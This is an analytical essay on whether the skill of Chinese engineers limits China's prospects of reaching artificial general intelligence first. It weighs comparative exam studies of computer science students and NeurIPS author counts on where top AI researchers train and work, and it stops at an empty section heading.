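# Does the quality of Chinese engineers limit China's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first?

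## The claim and what it could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are looser. *America Is Winning the Race for Global AI Primacy—for Now*, an essay on the site of CISAC, a Stanford centre for security studies, describes AGI as systems that equal or surpass humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

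In late 2026, American companies are ahead in the work towards artificial general intelligence. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, the best public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported these scores and attributed China's difficulties to scarce chips and tighter American defences against distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

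According to an older explanation, China is unlikely to make the decisive advance to AGI because its engineers, however numerous, are not good enough or not original enough.

### Terms, companies and people

A frontier model is one whose capabilities match or come close to the best available anywhere at the time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a developer needs to train, test and run models. A model's weights are the internal settings that shape how it responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Chinese companies have released many of their strongest models this way, though the practice is no longer universal.

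Six developers come up again and again:

- DeepSeek, a start-up whose open-weight models have spread widely, took no outside investment until June 2026 and then raised about 150 billion yuan within the year, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models, which rank among the most downloaded open-weight families. It withheld the weights of its newest flagship, as Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, reported.
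- Moonshot AI, a start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model in August 2026.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the largest AI revenue of six Chinese firms in estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which DonanımHaber's *Çinli yapay zekâlar kullanımda zirvedeler ama gelir üretmekte zorlanıyorlar* relayed.
- Tencent, the games and messaging company, makes the Hy models. Its chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work for OpenAI.

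Three big companies from other parts of the tech industry have also started to develop their own large language models, according to The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*.

"Chinese engineer" is more ambiguous than any of these terms. It can mean someone who trained in China, works in China, or is of Chinese descent. Kai-Fu Lee, the venture capitalist who once ran Google's business in China, works in China but comes from Taiwan and studied in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon. A Tsinghua graduate at an American laboratory trained in China but works elsewhere. Anyone judging Chinese schooling has to count people by where they trained, and anyone asking which country will build AGI first has to count them by where they work, regardless of descent in both cases.

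The difference affects how to interpret success stories. In *Will China Ever Be on the Cutting Edge of Global Innovation?*, the Washington think tank CSIS asked several experts about this. Freeman thought that any really successful Chinese technology venture had Western-educated Chinese people at its core, while Tse saw no clear pattern. If Freeman is right, a strong laboratory in Beijing is only weak evidence for the quality of Chinese universities.

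### The argument in three lines

Set out plainly, the sceptical argument runs like this:

1. The advance to AGI needs engineering or research of a certain quality.
2. China has too little of it.
3. So a Chinese-led breakthrough to AGI is unlikely.

A breakthrough here is a new method or system that advances the best available capability rather than matching what others have already shown. The conclusion also depends on assumptions that usually go unstated. China must be unable to make up for the shortage with more people, more money or methods that others have published. Its rivals must also be better supplied, since "too little" has to mean too little to win.

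Most of the dispute is about the second line, but the best-known challenge is to the first. Lee argued in his book *AI Superpowers*, which Fortune (2018) reviewed, that AI had moved from an "Age of Discovery", which favored brilliant researchers, to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers are enough and the advantage goes to whoever has the most data. Lee thought that was China. He made the same point about engineers in a talk that Stanford Engineering reported, saying "Young AI engineers will suffice."

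However, that remark was about "most applications", and AGI is not an application in this sense. Lee also granted in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that whoever makes the discovery has a huge edge during an era of discovery. If AGI can be reached by scaling and refining methods that everyone already knows, competent engineers with enough compute might get there, and the first premise requires very little. If AGI requires another discovery, Lee's reasoning favours the country with the most inventive researchers. Nobody knows which of these is true, and much of the disagreement about Chinese engineers is a disagreement about this question.

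### Four versions of the shortage

The second premise contains several claims, and writers switch between them. In a short article, *Chinese Can Innovate–But China Can’t*, Wadhwa (2013) wrote that most Chinese engineering graduates have poor skills, that Chinese companies copy, and that a rigged system holds inventive people back. He also found the students he had taught at Tsinghua no different from those he taught at Duke, Stanford and Berkeley. These claims could all be true, but they support quite different forecasts.

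The crudest version of the claim is that the average Chinese engineer is weak. Wadhwa wrote that China produced more than a million engineering graduates a year, seven times the American number, but that their skills were so poor that the vast majority became bureaucrats or factory workers. His team at Duke had looked into the count in 2005 and found that some of the "engineers" were car mechanics or technicians. If this version is right, Chinese students should score clearly lower than a comparable sample of American students on the same test, and equal scores would refute it.

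Even if the average Chinese engineer were weaker than the average American one, this would matter less than it seems to, because frontier laboratories hire from the top of the distribution. Suppose, for illustration, that ability follows a normal curve with the same spread in both countries, that the Chinese average is half a standard deviation below the American one, and that China has seven graduates for every American graduate. If laboratories hired only people at least three standard deviations above the American average, China would still have about 1.2 times as many candidates as the United States. If the threshold were four standard deviations, it would have about three-quarters as many. The lower average would therefore put China at a disadvantage only if progress depends on extremely rare people.

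Another version of the claim is that China has too few leading researchers. The usual way to count them is by authorship of papers at a top machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS. A low count among people who work in China would support this version, and a high or fast-rising count would weaken it. Counting researchers by where they trained would not test it, because a country can train many of them and then lose them. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, cites research that found 87% of Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Emigration can cause a real shortage, but that would not mean the researchers are weak or badly taught. If anything, demand for them from American laboratories suggests the opposite. Conference papers are also a rough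 measure, because they show that someone can do publishable research but not that he or she could open up a new approach.

A third claim is that China has able people, but that they follow other countries' advances rather than make their own. Kirby and McFarlan (2014), in *Why China Can't Innovate*, reported a common Western belief that China is "largely a land of rule-bound rote learners" where breakthroughs are rare. More recently, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has expressed a milder version. He thinks Chinese laboratories can close the gap but has questioned whether they can invent beyond the frontier (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has argued that Chinese language models rely heavily on American research, in an essay summarised in CSET's *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*.

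Evidence on originality is harder to interpret than evidence on skill. A method that starts in a Chinese laboratory and spreads to the leading American ones would count against the claim, while years of models that only reproduce foreign results would support it. A model that matches the best ones at a fraction of the cost is harder to classify, because it may take real invention but not the kind that advances the best capability. Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, also makes originality harder to judge, because the resulting model shows less of what the laboratory's own staff could have done unaided. Qian points out that compute shortages leave researchers in China less free to experiment with new ideas, so a poor record of invention could reflect a lack of chips as easily as a lack of imagination.

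The last version of the claim is that institutions are the problem. The economist Yasheng Huang argues, as The Japan Times' *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2024) summarised it, that China can innovate but that its creativity has been stifled by a social and political order centred on the imperial examination and dating from the Sui dynasty, some fourteen centuries ago. Others look at present-day universities. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* described a system in which the Ministry of Education keeps tight control, presidents and deans hold great power, and research projects often come down from above. Brookings' *The Ties that Bind* quoted a complaint from the *Harvard Business Review* that the governance of state universities leaves "too many decisions to too few, too self-important, people." *China-AI forecasts*, a post on an AI-safety forum, argues that China probably needs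 rule-of-law reforms before it can compete for the lead in AI.

Of the four, only this one predicts that the same people will do better elsewhere, so it is testable in principle. Wadhwa offered some evidence for it, noting that Chinese immigrants had founded 12% of Silicon Valley's start-ups and contributed to 17% of America's global patents. This is suggestive, but emigrants are not a random sample of the population and may be unusually able or bold. The strongest evidence against it would be original work from laboratories inside China under the existing political order. Much of the complaint concerns state universities, whereas the developers listed above are companies. Wadhwa extended it to business, where he saw a system geared to firms with official connections, but whether that describes a start-up like DeepSeek is a separate question.

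Someone who holds the institutional version has in effect given up the claim that the quality of engineers is the limit. On that view, the engineers are good enough, and a reform or an unusually well-run company could remove the obstacle.

### An early assessment from Xiamen

AGI researchers were arguing about this well before China had any large language models. In the summer of 2009 Ben Goertzel, who led the open-source AGI project OpenCog, spent four weeks in China, where he organised a summer school on AGI and worked with Hugo de Garis, whose laboratory at Xiamen University was trying to build an artificial brain. *The China-Brain Project* (de Garis, Shi and colleagues, including Goertzel, 2009) describes a four-year plan, with a budget of 10.5 million yuan, to evolve between 10,000 and 50,000 small neural networks one at a time on special hardware, and then connect them according to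 designs drawn up by human "brain architects".

Goertzel wanted to check de Garis's stories about China's potential, and he ended up mostly agreeing with them. He thought Chinese education was very good at advanced mathematics and the theory of algorithms, both of which he considered important for AGI. He also noticed a willingness to work long hours. He liked that AI carried no stigma among Chinese funders, who treated it like any other advanced technology, while American funders had grown wary of it after earlier disappointments.

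His list of weaknesses is more relevant to the later argument because it does not include the engineers. He called China's software engineers "great" and said he was worried about how people managed software projects. China had no large, advanced software industry at the time, so few people had run complex projects with the quick, iterative methods he thought AGI required. University education was confined to narrow disciplines, although AGI research needed broader training. In many workplaces people hesitated to offer new ideas or criticise those of higher-status colleagues, although he had seen exceptions and thought good management could fix the problem. Travel restrictions and blocked websites also cut researchers off from colleagues abroad.

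Goertzel's remedy was to recruit foreign experts, who would bring interdisciplinary teaching, project management and experience of running research groups without much hierarchy. He thought China might leapfrog everyone else if it could attract enough of them. He predicted that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because it had not recruited and kept these experts. He added that Chinese researchers did not lack good ideas.

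Goertzel's assessment is one visitor's impression after a month in China, and he himself called it a gut feeling. He also had a personal interest, since he was thinking of moving to China and was discussing research funding with Chinese universities. By 2011 he held a research professorship at Xiamen (Dambrot 2011). His assessment is also partly out of date. China no longer lacks a software industry, as ByteDance and Tencent show. Goertzel expected foreigners to come, but the prominent arrivals Qian names, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, are Chinese researchers who returned from the United States. Still, he distinguished between able engineers and the arrangements they work under, which many later writers did not do.

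### The complaint from the other side

On the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic, a user called DMMF questioned the common assumption that China would build AGI if Western organisations stopped. DMMF's reasons included China's "historical lack of cutting edge innovative technology research", its trouble getting semiconductors, and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the ruling party. One commenter replied, "Why assume Chinese incompetence in the area of AI?" The commenter thought this assumption unwise and in some cases prejudiced, and pointed to China's investment, its large pool of researchers and engineers, and its data.

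The objection is fair, since DMMF had offered no measurement of Chinese research. But the reply consisted mostly of quantities, and a person who doubts the quality of Chinese engineers already knows that there are many of them. Another participant in DMMF's thread, who had spent almost a decade in China, thought the country was far behind and unlikely to catch up quickly, citing its long failure to build a semiconductor industry. In a further reply, someone asked what time frame everyone had in mind, and suggested that China would very likely not achieve AGI in a year but probably would if left alone for a century. Reaching AGI first is a much stricter standard than reaching it eventually, so evidence that settles one question may not settle the other.

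Thin evidence was a wider problem. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* noted a "near absence of data-driven research" on the subject by American and European observers, particularly research using Chinese-language sources.

After DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appeared, *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected past predictions dismissing China and asked the people who made them to admit they were wrong. Several declined. One replied that the two models were impressive but had not advanced the absolute frontier of capability, so they did not clearly refute what he had endorsed. Another commenter thought everyone had expected a Chinese fast follower, a laboratory that quickly reproduces and improves on what others have shown to be possible. The post's author then asked for a test that both sides could agree on in advance. The reply was to watch for a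 large, government-directed concentration of compute. That would be a sign that China was racing towards AGI, but it would reveal very little about how good its engineers are.

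## How good the average Chinese engineering graduate is

The idea that most Chinese engineers are poorly trained comes in large part from interviews with recruiters. In 2005 the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, spoke to 83 human-resources professionals who hired graduates in low-wage countries. It asked how many out of a hundred graduates with the right degree they could employ if they had jobs for all of them. For Chinese engineers, they said about ten. China had some 1.6 million young engineers at the time, so McKinsey counted about 160,000 as suitable for multinationals, roughly as many as Britain had.

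But "suitable" meant suitable for a foreign company, which depends on more than engineering skill. The recruiters complained about poor English. They also thought Chinese degrees were heavy on theory and light on projects and teamwork, which is a more serious criticism where AI work is concerned. McKinsey added that graduates were scattered across the country and often did not move for work, so a foreign employer could not reach many of them. China Daily (2006) reported that General Electric, the law firm Freshfields and the accountants Ernst & Young were struggling to find qualified people, "especially those who speak English". A graduate who was excellent at algorithms but spoke no English could easily have been judged unsuitable, although this would not matter to a Chinese AI company that works in Mandarin.

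The ten per cent figure therefore summarises what some recruiters believed two decades ago about hiring for foreign firms. It may have reflected a real weakness in skill, but it can't show how large that weakness was.

### Who counts as an engineer

Around the same time, researchers at Duke University, including Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa, examined the opposite worry, that China was producing overwhelming numbers of engineers. American articles often claimed that in 2004 China had graduated 600,000 engineers and India 350,000, against 70,000 in the United States. According to Duke's *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate*, the Chinese and Indian totals included three-year programmes and diplomas, while the American total covered only accredited four-year degrees.

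Counting technicians as engineers exaggerates China's advantage in numbers. It also makes the average "Chinese engineer" look worse, because some of the people counted never studied engineering in the American sense. The huge total and the low average quality are therefore partly results of the same counting problem.

The Duke researchers also tried to distinguish "dynamic" engineers, who are capable of abstract thinking and high-level problem-solving, from "transactional" engineers, who have solid technical training but are "less likely to generate out-of-the-box solutions", as a later Duke report quoted in the Duke Chronicle (2008) put it. Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *Filling the Engineering Gap* credits the terms to Richard Schroth of the consultancy Katzenbach Partners, who contributed to the study. Sceptics about China need a distinction close to this one, but the definitions don't show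 how common each kind of engineer is. For the claim that American programmes have the advantage in producing dynamic engineers, the Chronicle relied on McKinsey's survey. The Duke work and the McKinsey survey, the two best-known sources on the weakness of Chinese engineers, are therefore less independent than they look.

In Duke's survey of employers, 75% of respondents said that India had an adequate to large supply of well-qualified entry-level engineers. The researchers had expected companies to report trouble hiring in India but not in China. A likely reason for the result, given in Bloomberg BusinessWeek's *The Real Problem with Outsourcing* (2006), is that most of these companies did not insist on a four-year degree. Forty per cent hired engineers with two- or three-year qualifications, and another 17% would do so if the applicant had extra training or experience. How many good engineers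 employers find in a country therefore depends heavily on their requirements.

In a 2007 follow-up report, the Duke team raised the concern that China was racing ahead of both the United States and India in its ability to do basic research, according to CIO Insight's *Study*. The team apparently thought China's research system could be getting stronger even though its graduate numbers were padded.

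### A common exam

Checking the claim about average skill requires giving students in both countries the same test. Prashant Loyalka, an education researcher at Stanford, and an international team published such a comparison in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2019. They selected nationally representative samples of final-year computer science students in four countries. According to Stanford News' *Computer science college seniors in U.S. outperform peers* (2019), the team tested 678 students in China, 364 in India and 551 in Russia, and used assessment data on 6,847 in the United States.

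The two-hour exam came from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a non-profit American testing organisation, and covered programming, algorithms, software engineering and other principles of computer science. Perry identified it in *U.S. Students Have Achieved World Domination in Computer Science Skills* as the ETS Major Field Test in Computer Science, which the team translated for students in China and Russia.

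The American students did much better, outscoring those in each of China, India and Russia by 0.76 to 0.88 standard deviations. The differences among those three countries were small and not statistically significant.

A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. A gap of 0.8 standard deviations puts the average American student above roughly 79% of the Chinese students, which matches Loyalka's description of "about 80 percent". But if the spread is the same in both countries, about one Chinese student in five would still beat the American average, and a Chinese student picked at random would outscore a random American nearly three times in ten.

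The same pattern held at elite institutions, where students in the United States outscored those in China, India and Russia by about 0.85 standard deviations. Times Higher Education's *US computer science graduates outperform global rivals in tests* reported that elite students in the other three countries did about as well as American students overall, or slightly worse.

The elite result doesn't show how the best students at Tsinghua compare with the best at MIT, because the researchers defined elite too broadly. In the United States, they included institutions whose students averaged at least 1,250 out of 1,600 on the usual admissions tests. These institutions produce about 20% of the country's computer science graduates, according to Government Technology. So although AI laboratories recruit heavily from elite universities, the elite result may not be the more damaging one for China.

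America's lead remained when Loyalka's team counted only domestic students, whom they took to be the 89.1% of the American sample who reported that English was their only best language. This is evidence against the popular explanation that America leads because foreign students, many of them Chinese, hold up the standard of its universities.

The evidence supports the simplest version of the sceptical claim, that the average Chinese graduate is weaker than the average American one. Chinese computer science students scored 0.8 standard deviations lower than comparable Americans on the same exam, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. The ETS exam could suit American courses better, although it follows national and international guidelines on what computer science students should learn. Students also had nothing at stake and may not all have tried equally hard. These effects may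 explain some of the gap, but they would have to be large to explain all of it.

### What happens during the degree

A gap at graduation could mean that China's universities admit weaker students or that they teach them less. Loyalka and a larger team examined this question in a second study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2021 and summarised for a general audience in *STEM Student Learning across Countries* (Loyalka, Liu and Chirikov, 2021). The team tested more than 30,000 computer science and electrical engineering undergraduates in China, India and Russia on critical thinking, mathematics and physics, and added existing American data on critical thinking.

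The ETS critical thinking test used here required students to develop valid arguments, evaluate evidence, understand implications and tell causation from explanation, according to *University Education in China*, a brief from SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy.

At the start of their degrees, Chinese students were about as good at critical thinking as Americans and much better than Indians and Russians. They were also better than Indians and Russians at mathematics and physics. Even first-year students at China's non-elite institutions were substantially better at critical thinking than first-year students at India's elite ones. This is evidence against the view that Chinese schools produce rote learners who can't reason.

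Over the first two years, the Chinese students then either did not improve or got worse in mathematics and physics, while Indian students improved in both subjects and Russian students improved in mathematics. The Chinese students' critical thinking barely improved in the first two years and declined in the last two. American students, who had started at the same level in critical thinking, made large gains over the same period and finished far ahead. The study has no American scores for mathematics or physics, so it cannot show whether Chinese engineers are behind Americans in the subjects where China's schools have the strongest reputation.

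The losses were concentrated at non-elite institutions, according to a passage from the study reproduced in the Chinese blog post *大学STEM教育的技能水平和收获* (zhangrelay, 2023). Critical thinking scores there fell by 0.505 standard deviations between the start of the third year and the end of the fourth, and mathematics scores fell by 0.333 over the first two years. On a bell curve, a drop of half a standard deviation takes an average student down to about the 31st percentile of the group's starting scores. Students at elite institutions made no gains in any of the three areas over their first two years, but they started from a much higher level.

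Stanford Graduate School of Education's *Study finds Chinese students excel in critical thinking. Until college* quotes Loyalka's explanation that Chinese students start university far ahead but arrive exhausted and have little incentive to put in much effort. The blogger had personally seen students give up on courses and copy their assignments and reports, and asked how anyone could improve that way.

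A survey of Chinese undergraduates partly fits this account. *Quality of effort in college activities and learning gains* compared their answers with American norms and found that the Chinese students reported using libraries, computers and campus facilities more, but putting less effort into their courses and having less contact with teaching staff. They also thought they had gained less in intellectual skills, though more in science and technology. These are students' own impressions rather than test results, so they support Loyalka's explanation only weakly.

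The final-year decline may partly reflect low effort on the test rather than lost ability. Students who are looking for a job or preparing for postgraduate entrance exams may not try hard on a test that has no consequences. But low effort would have to affect Chinese students and not American ones, who were improving at the same stage.

The two studies give some support to the institutional version of the claim, that the problem lies in the universities rather than in the ability of the students who enter them, though nobody gave first-year students the computer science exam. Students who reason as well as Americans at 18 could presumably keep up with them later if they had better teaching or stronger incentives, and a good employer might provide some of both.

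### Newer evidence

No later study appears to have given computer science students in both countries the same exam. The students in both of Loyalka's studies took their tests before 2020, so most are probably now several years into their careers. The results describe part of today's workforce reasonably well, but they cannot show whether Chinese universities have improved since.

The most recent evidence covers only critical thinking. *Critical thinking skills of Chinese students* (Qu, Chang and Fan, 2026) pooled 79 studies with 8,860 participants in mainland China who took the California Critical Thinking Skills Test or its Chinese version. Chinese undergraduates answered an average of 43% of the test's 34 multiple-choice questions correctly and Americans 47%, a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. The Chinese students were 0.85 standard deviations behind on inference (drawing conclusions from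 evidence) but 0.28 ahead on evaluation (judging how credible a claim is and how well an argument supports it). Engineering students averaged 47%, below students of medicine and the liberal arts.

The overall gap is uncertain. It rests on 25 sets of results for Chinese undergraduates, while a larger set of 63 undergraduate groups in the same paper averages 48%, which would put the Chinese students slightly above the Americans. Most of the underlying studies are dissertations, often with fewer than a hundred participants, and their results differ so much that Qu and colleagues warn against treating the pooled average as a precise estimate for all Chinese students.

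Qu and colleagues also found no significant difference between school pupils, undergraduates and postgraduates. This is consistent with Loyalka's finding that students gain little at university, but it gives no particular support to the steep decline in the final two years. They also cite a study in which 1,042 students from China's top universities outperformed American students on an ETS critical thinking test. If that result holds up, the average Chinese engineering graduate may be a poor guide to the people the best employers hire.

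*Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña and colleagues, 2025) is a qualitative study based on interviews. Although it was published in 2025, its account of Chinese AI relies largely on material from about 2017 to 2019, before large language models became the centre of the field. It is better to treat it as a description of that period than as evidence about engineers in 2025.

### Where average skill matters

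Most engineers who work with AI will fit existing models into factories, hospitals, banks and phone apps, and will never try to build AGI. Ordinary graduates matter a great deal in this applied work.

Kai-Fu Lee's "Age of Implementation", in which he compared AI with electricity, is about this kind of work. If he is right, China could do well with a lower average, as long as enough graduates were competent. Arenal and colleagues found China's progress in AI mainly in consumer services, which is consistent with Lee's view.

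Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, starts from a similar idea but is less optimistic about China. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with uses across the economy take decades to spread, and that they spread fastest where many ordinary engineers know how to adapt them. One of his examples is the period around 1900, when Germany had outstanding scientists but the United States trained mechanical engineers more widely and made better use of new machinery. Ding thinks America also has the broader base of AI skills today. In his view, observers overrate China because they look at its most impressive research and pay too little attention to how slowly new technology spreads through its economy.

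Loyalka's results support Ding more than Lee. Non-elite institutions train the great majority of students, and Chinese students lost the most ground there. Lee could reply that fitting an existing model into an app requires little theory, and that China has enough capable people even if the average is low. Neither study tested this reply, because neither measured how well graduates do such work on the job.

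If Ding is right, China's weakness is that skills are not spread widely enough, while its best researchers are comparatively strong. Sceptics about a Chinese breakthrough have to assume almost the opposite, that China can apply technology competently but lacks the people to invent it. The quality of average graduates mainly affects how quickly AI spreads, so it is weak evidence against Chinese invention.

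Lee and Ding write mainly about what happens after a discovery, and their arguments don't establish who will make the next one. A lower national average matters less to frontier laboratories, which hire from the top of the distribution. The exam that Loyalka's team used also has known answers, whereas finding a new way to build AI systems means choosing a good question and spending months on it without knowing whether the work will succeed. Broad skill could still contribute indirectly by helping companies sell more AI services, which would give them more money for research. But more direct evidence about a breakthrough has to come from the small group of people who do that research.

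## How many leading AI researchers China trains, keeps and loses

The gap of 0.8 standard deviations between Chinese and American computer science students could matter far more at the top than in the middle. If skill follows a normal curve, the number of people above a threshold t is

N × (1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ))

where N is the number of graduates, μ is their average skill, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. Set the American average at 0 and the Chinese average at −0.8, and give both countries a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 3 is then three standard deviations above the American average but 3.8 above the Chinese one. About 0.135% of American graduates would pass it and 0.0072% of Chinese graduates, a ratio of about 19 to 1.

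China can make up part of this through sheer numbers. In 2020 it awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), against half a million in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post article. These totals cover much more than computer science, so they are only a rough guide. With them, the formula gives these results:

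| Threshold (standard deviations above the American average) | American graduates above it | Chinese graduates above it | Americans for each Chinese graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79,300 | 61,100 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 11,400 | 4,300 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 675 | 123 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 12 |

If this were right, the sceptics would have a very strong case, and it would get stronger the higher they set the bar.

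Conference data contradict the formula. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (23 September 2026), examines researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. Of those it traced, 57% had a first degree from China and 13% had one from the United States. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the counts as 5,903 and 1,369, or 4.3 Chinese-trained researchers for each American-trained one. At a threshold of three standard deviations, the formula gives about 0.2, which is too low by a factor of more than twenty.

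### Why the simple calculation fails

If Chinese graduates have a lower average skill but the same spread, China's advantage among people above the threshold can't exceed its 3.4 to 1 advantage in graduates, however low the threshold is. The actual ratio is 4.3 to 1, so either the STEM totals are a poor guide to who goes into AI or at least one of the assumptions about skill is wrong.

The assumption of equal spread is the most fragile. With the gap still at 0.8 and the threshold at 3, the two countries have equal numbers above the threshold if the Chinese standard deviation is 13% larger than the American one. If it is 30% larger, China leads by roughly the observed 4.3 to 1. A difference in spread that would be easy to overlook in the middle of the distribution can therefore reverse the result at the top. The gap between the averages does not show whether such a difference exists.

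Chinese higher education combines a very large number of ordinary institutions with a few extremely selective ones, so a single normal curve probably describes its graduates' skills badly. The average mostly reflects the ordinary institutions, while the top mostly reflects the selective ones. Nine of the ten universities that awarded the most first degrees to NeurIPS 2025 authors were Chinese, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a translation of an article in The Economist. Tsinghua alone awarded first degrees to 4% of the authors, compared with 1% for MIT, the leading American university. Loyalka's "elite" category was too broad to single out universities like these.

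Training abroad could also explain some of the discrepancy, because someone with a first degree from Tsinghua and a doctorate from Stanford counts as Chinese-origin despite being partly trained in America. But it can't explain most of it. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reported from the same analysis that about three-fifths of the researchers with Chinese first degrees continued their studies in China, and the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work.

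About two-fifths of Chinese university students take STEM subjects, roughly double the American share. The degree totals already include this difference, but they don't cover what graduates do next. If talented Chinese graduates are more likely to go into AI research, and talented Americans to go into finance or found companies, the conference will have more Chinese authors than the formula predicts.

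Supervision, persistence and access to compute also affect who publishes, and the exam measured none of them. This doesn't make Loyalka's result wrong, but nobody can extrapolate from average students to leading researchers, so the researchers have to be counted directly.

### Carnegie China's count

NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025. Ma and Yang traced 10,280 of these authors, about 40%, from first degree to current employer. Their data came from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang processed the data with AI tools and had people check the results. They looked up employers in the year after the conference, so the 2025 figures show where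 people worked in 2026.

In this sample, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Three years earlier, 27% had worked in China and 46% in the United States. Retention, meaning the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who work there, rose in China from 57% to 69%. That was below the rates in the United States (89%) and South Korea (77%) but above Europe's (60%).

China nevertheless lost more researchers than it gained. The Carnegie Endowment puts its net loss at 1,729 and the American net gain at 2,145. Both figures include moves made in any year. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6% of the 10,280 researchers, or about 4,174, work in China. Subtracting that from the 5,903 with Chinese first degrees gives 1,729, so China's net loss is the number of Chinese-trained researchers working abroad minus the number of foreign-trained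 researchers working in China. It covers only the sample. For all NeurIPS authors, the net loss would be about 4,300 if the rest resemble the people Ma and Yang traced.

In the study's most quoted ratio, 30 researchers with a Chinese first degree worked in the United States for each one with an American first degree working in China, down from 46 in 2022. Part of this imbalance arises because China trains many more researchers. Allowing for that, a Chinese-trained researcher was still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained one was to work in China.

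Of the researchers working in China, 97% had taken their first degree in the country where they worked, compared with 34% of those working in the United States. Little more than a hundred people in the sample worked in China with a first degree from another country.

Goertzel thought China needed to recruit foreign experts, but it has hardly begun to do so. Over the past two years the government has tried to attract them with a visa for scientists and generous research grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described little success. China reached 41% almost entirely with people it had educated itself, and it lacks the foreign talent that American laboratories depend on.

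These results count against the claim that China has too few leading researchers. More of them work in China than anywhere else, at least among people who publish at NeurIPS, even though many have emigrated. If China had retained researchers at the American rate, it would have had about 1,200 more in the sample and just over half the total.

### The Economist's count and Digital Science's

In early 2026, The Economist examined a random sample of 600 NeurIPS 2025 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37% of these researchers worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. About half had a first degree from China, up from 29% in 2019.

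These shares are lower than Carnegie's, partly by chance. The margin of error on the 37% could be as large as 4 percentage points either way, rather than the roughly 1.5 points expected from 4,000 independent people, because co-authors often work in the same place. Carnegie's sample also required complete profiles, while The Economist's random draw of papers did not. China and the United States together account for 75% of Carnegie's researchers and 69% of The Economist's, so people who are easy to trace may be more likely to work in one of the two. But both counts have about 1.2 researchers based in China for each one based in the United States.

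Carnegie and The Economist may disagree about how far America depends on Chinese graduates. According to Paulson Institute figures that KrASIA quotes, 38% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Carnegie reports a rise of four percentage points since 2022, which would bring that share to about 42%. The Economist found roughly 35%, equal to the share with an American first degree. The dependence is large on either figure, but its growth is less certain than Carnegie's takeaways suggest.

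The two teams' close agreement on everything else is only partly reassuring, because they used the same conference and the same proxy for origin, and any flaw in those choices affects both. Both followed the approach in *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* from MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) instead examined the institutions behind every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and concluded that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco increasingly shape the field.

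Digital Science, a research technology company, counts a much broader group, which includes anyone active in AI research, whether or not they have ever published at a leading conference. It identifies them through Dimensions, its database of publications and grants. In July 2025 the company put the Chinese total at 30,000 (Ellis, 2025, *New report shows China dominates in AI research*). By November 2026, 凤凰网 was citing Digital Science figures of 51,000 for China and 14,000 for the United States. China is unlikely to have gained 21,000 researchers in little over a year, so the company probably changed its definition or its data. A separate report put China's AI research workforce at 52,000 in 2024, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2015 (zhangxinyue, 2025, *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase*).

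Totals like these depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. China has about 3.6 times as many active AI researchers as the United States, but only 1.2 times as many NeurIPS authors. China's lead therefore seems to shrink as the standard rises, as the sceptics would expect, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different methods. Much of the shrinkage must come from emigration rather than ability, because 4.3 times as many NeurIPS authors took their first degree in China as in the United States.

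If America's advantage keeps growing as the group of researchers gets more selective, America could still be ahead among the few hundred best. Conference authorship can't show whether this is so, because it doesn't distinguish among researchers whose papers were accepted.

### What a conference paper misses

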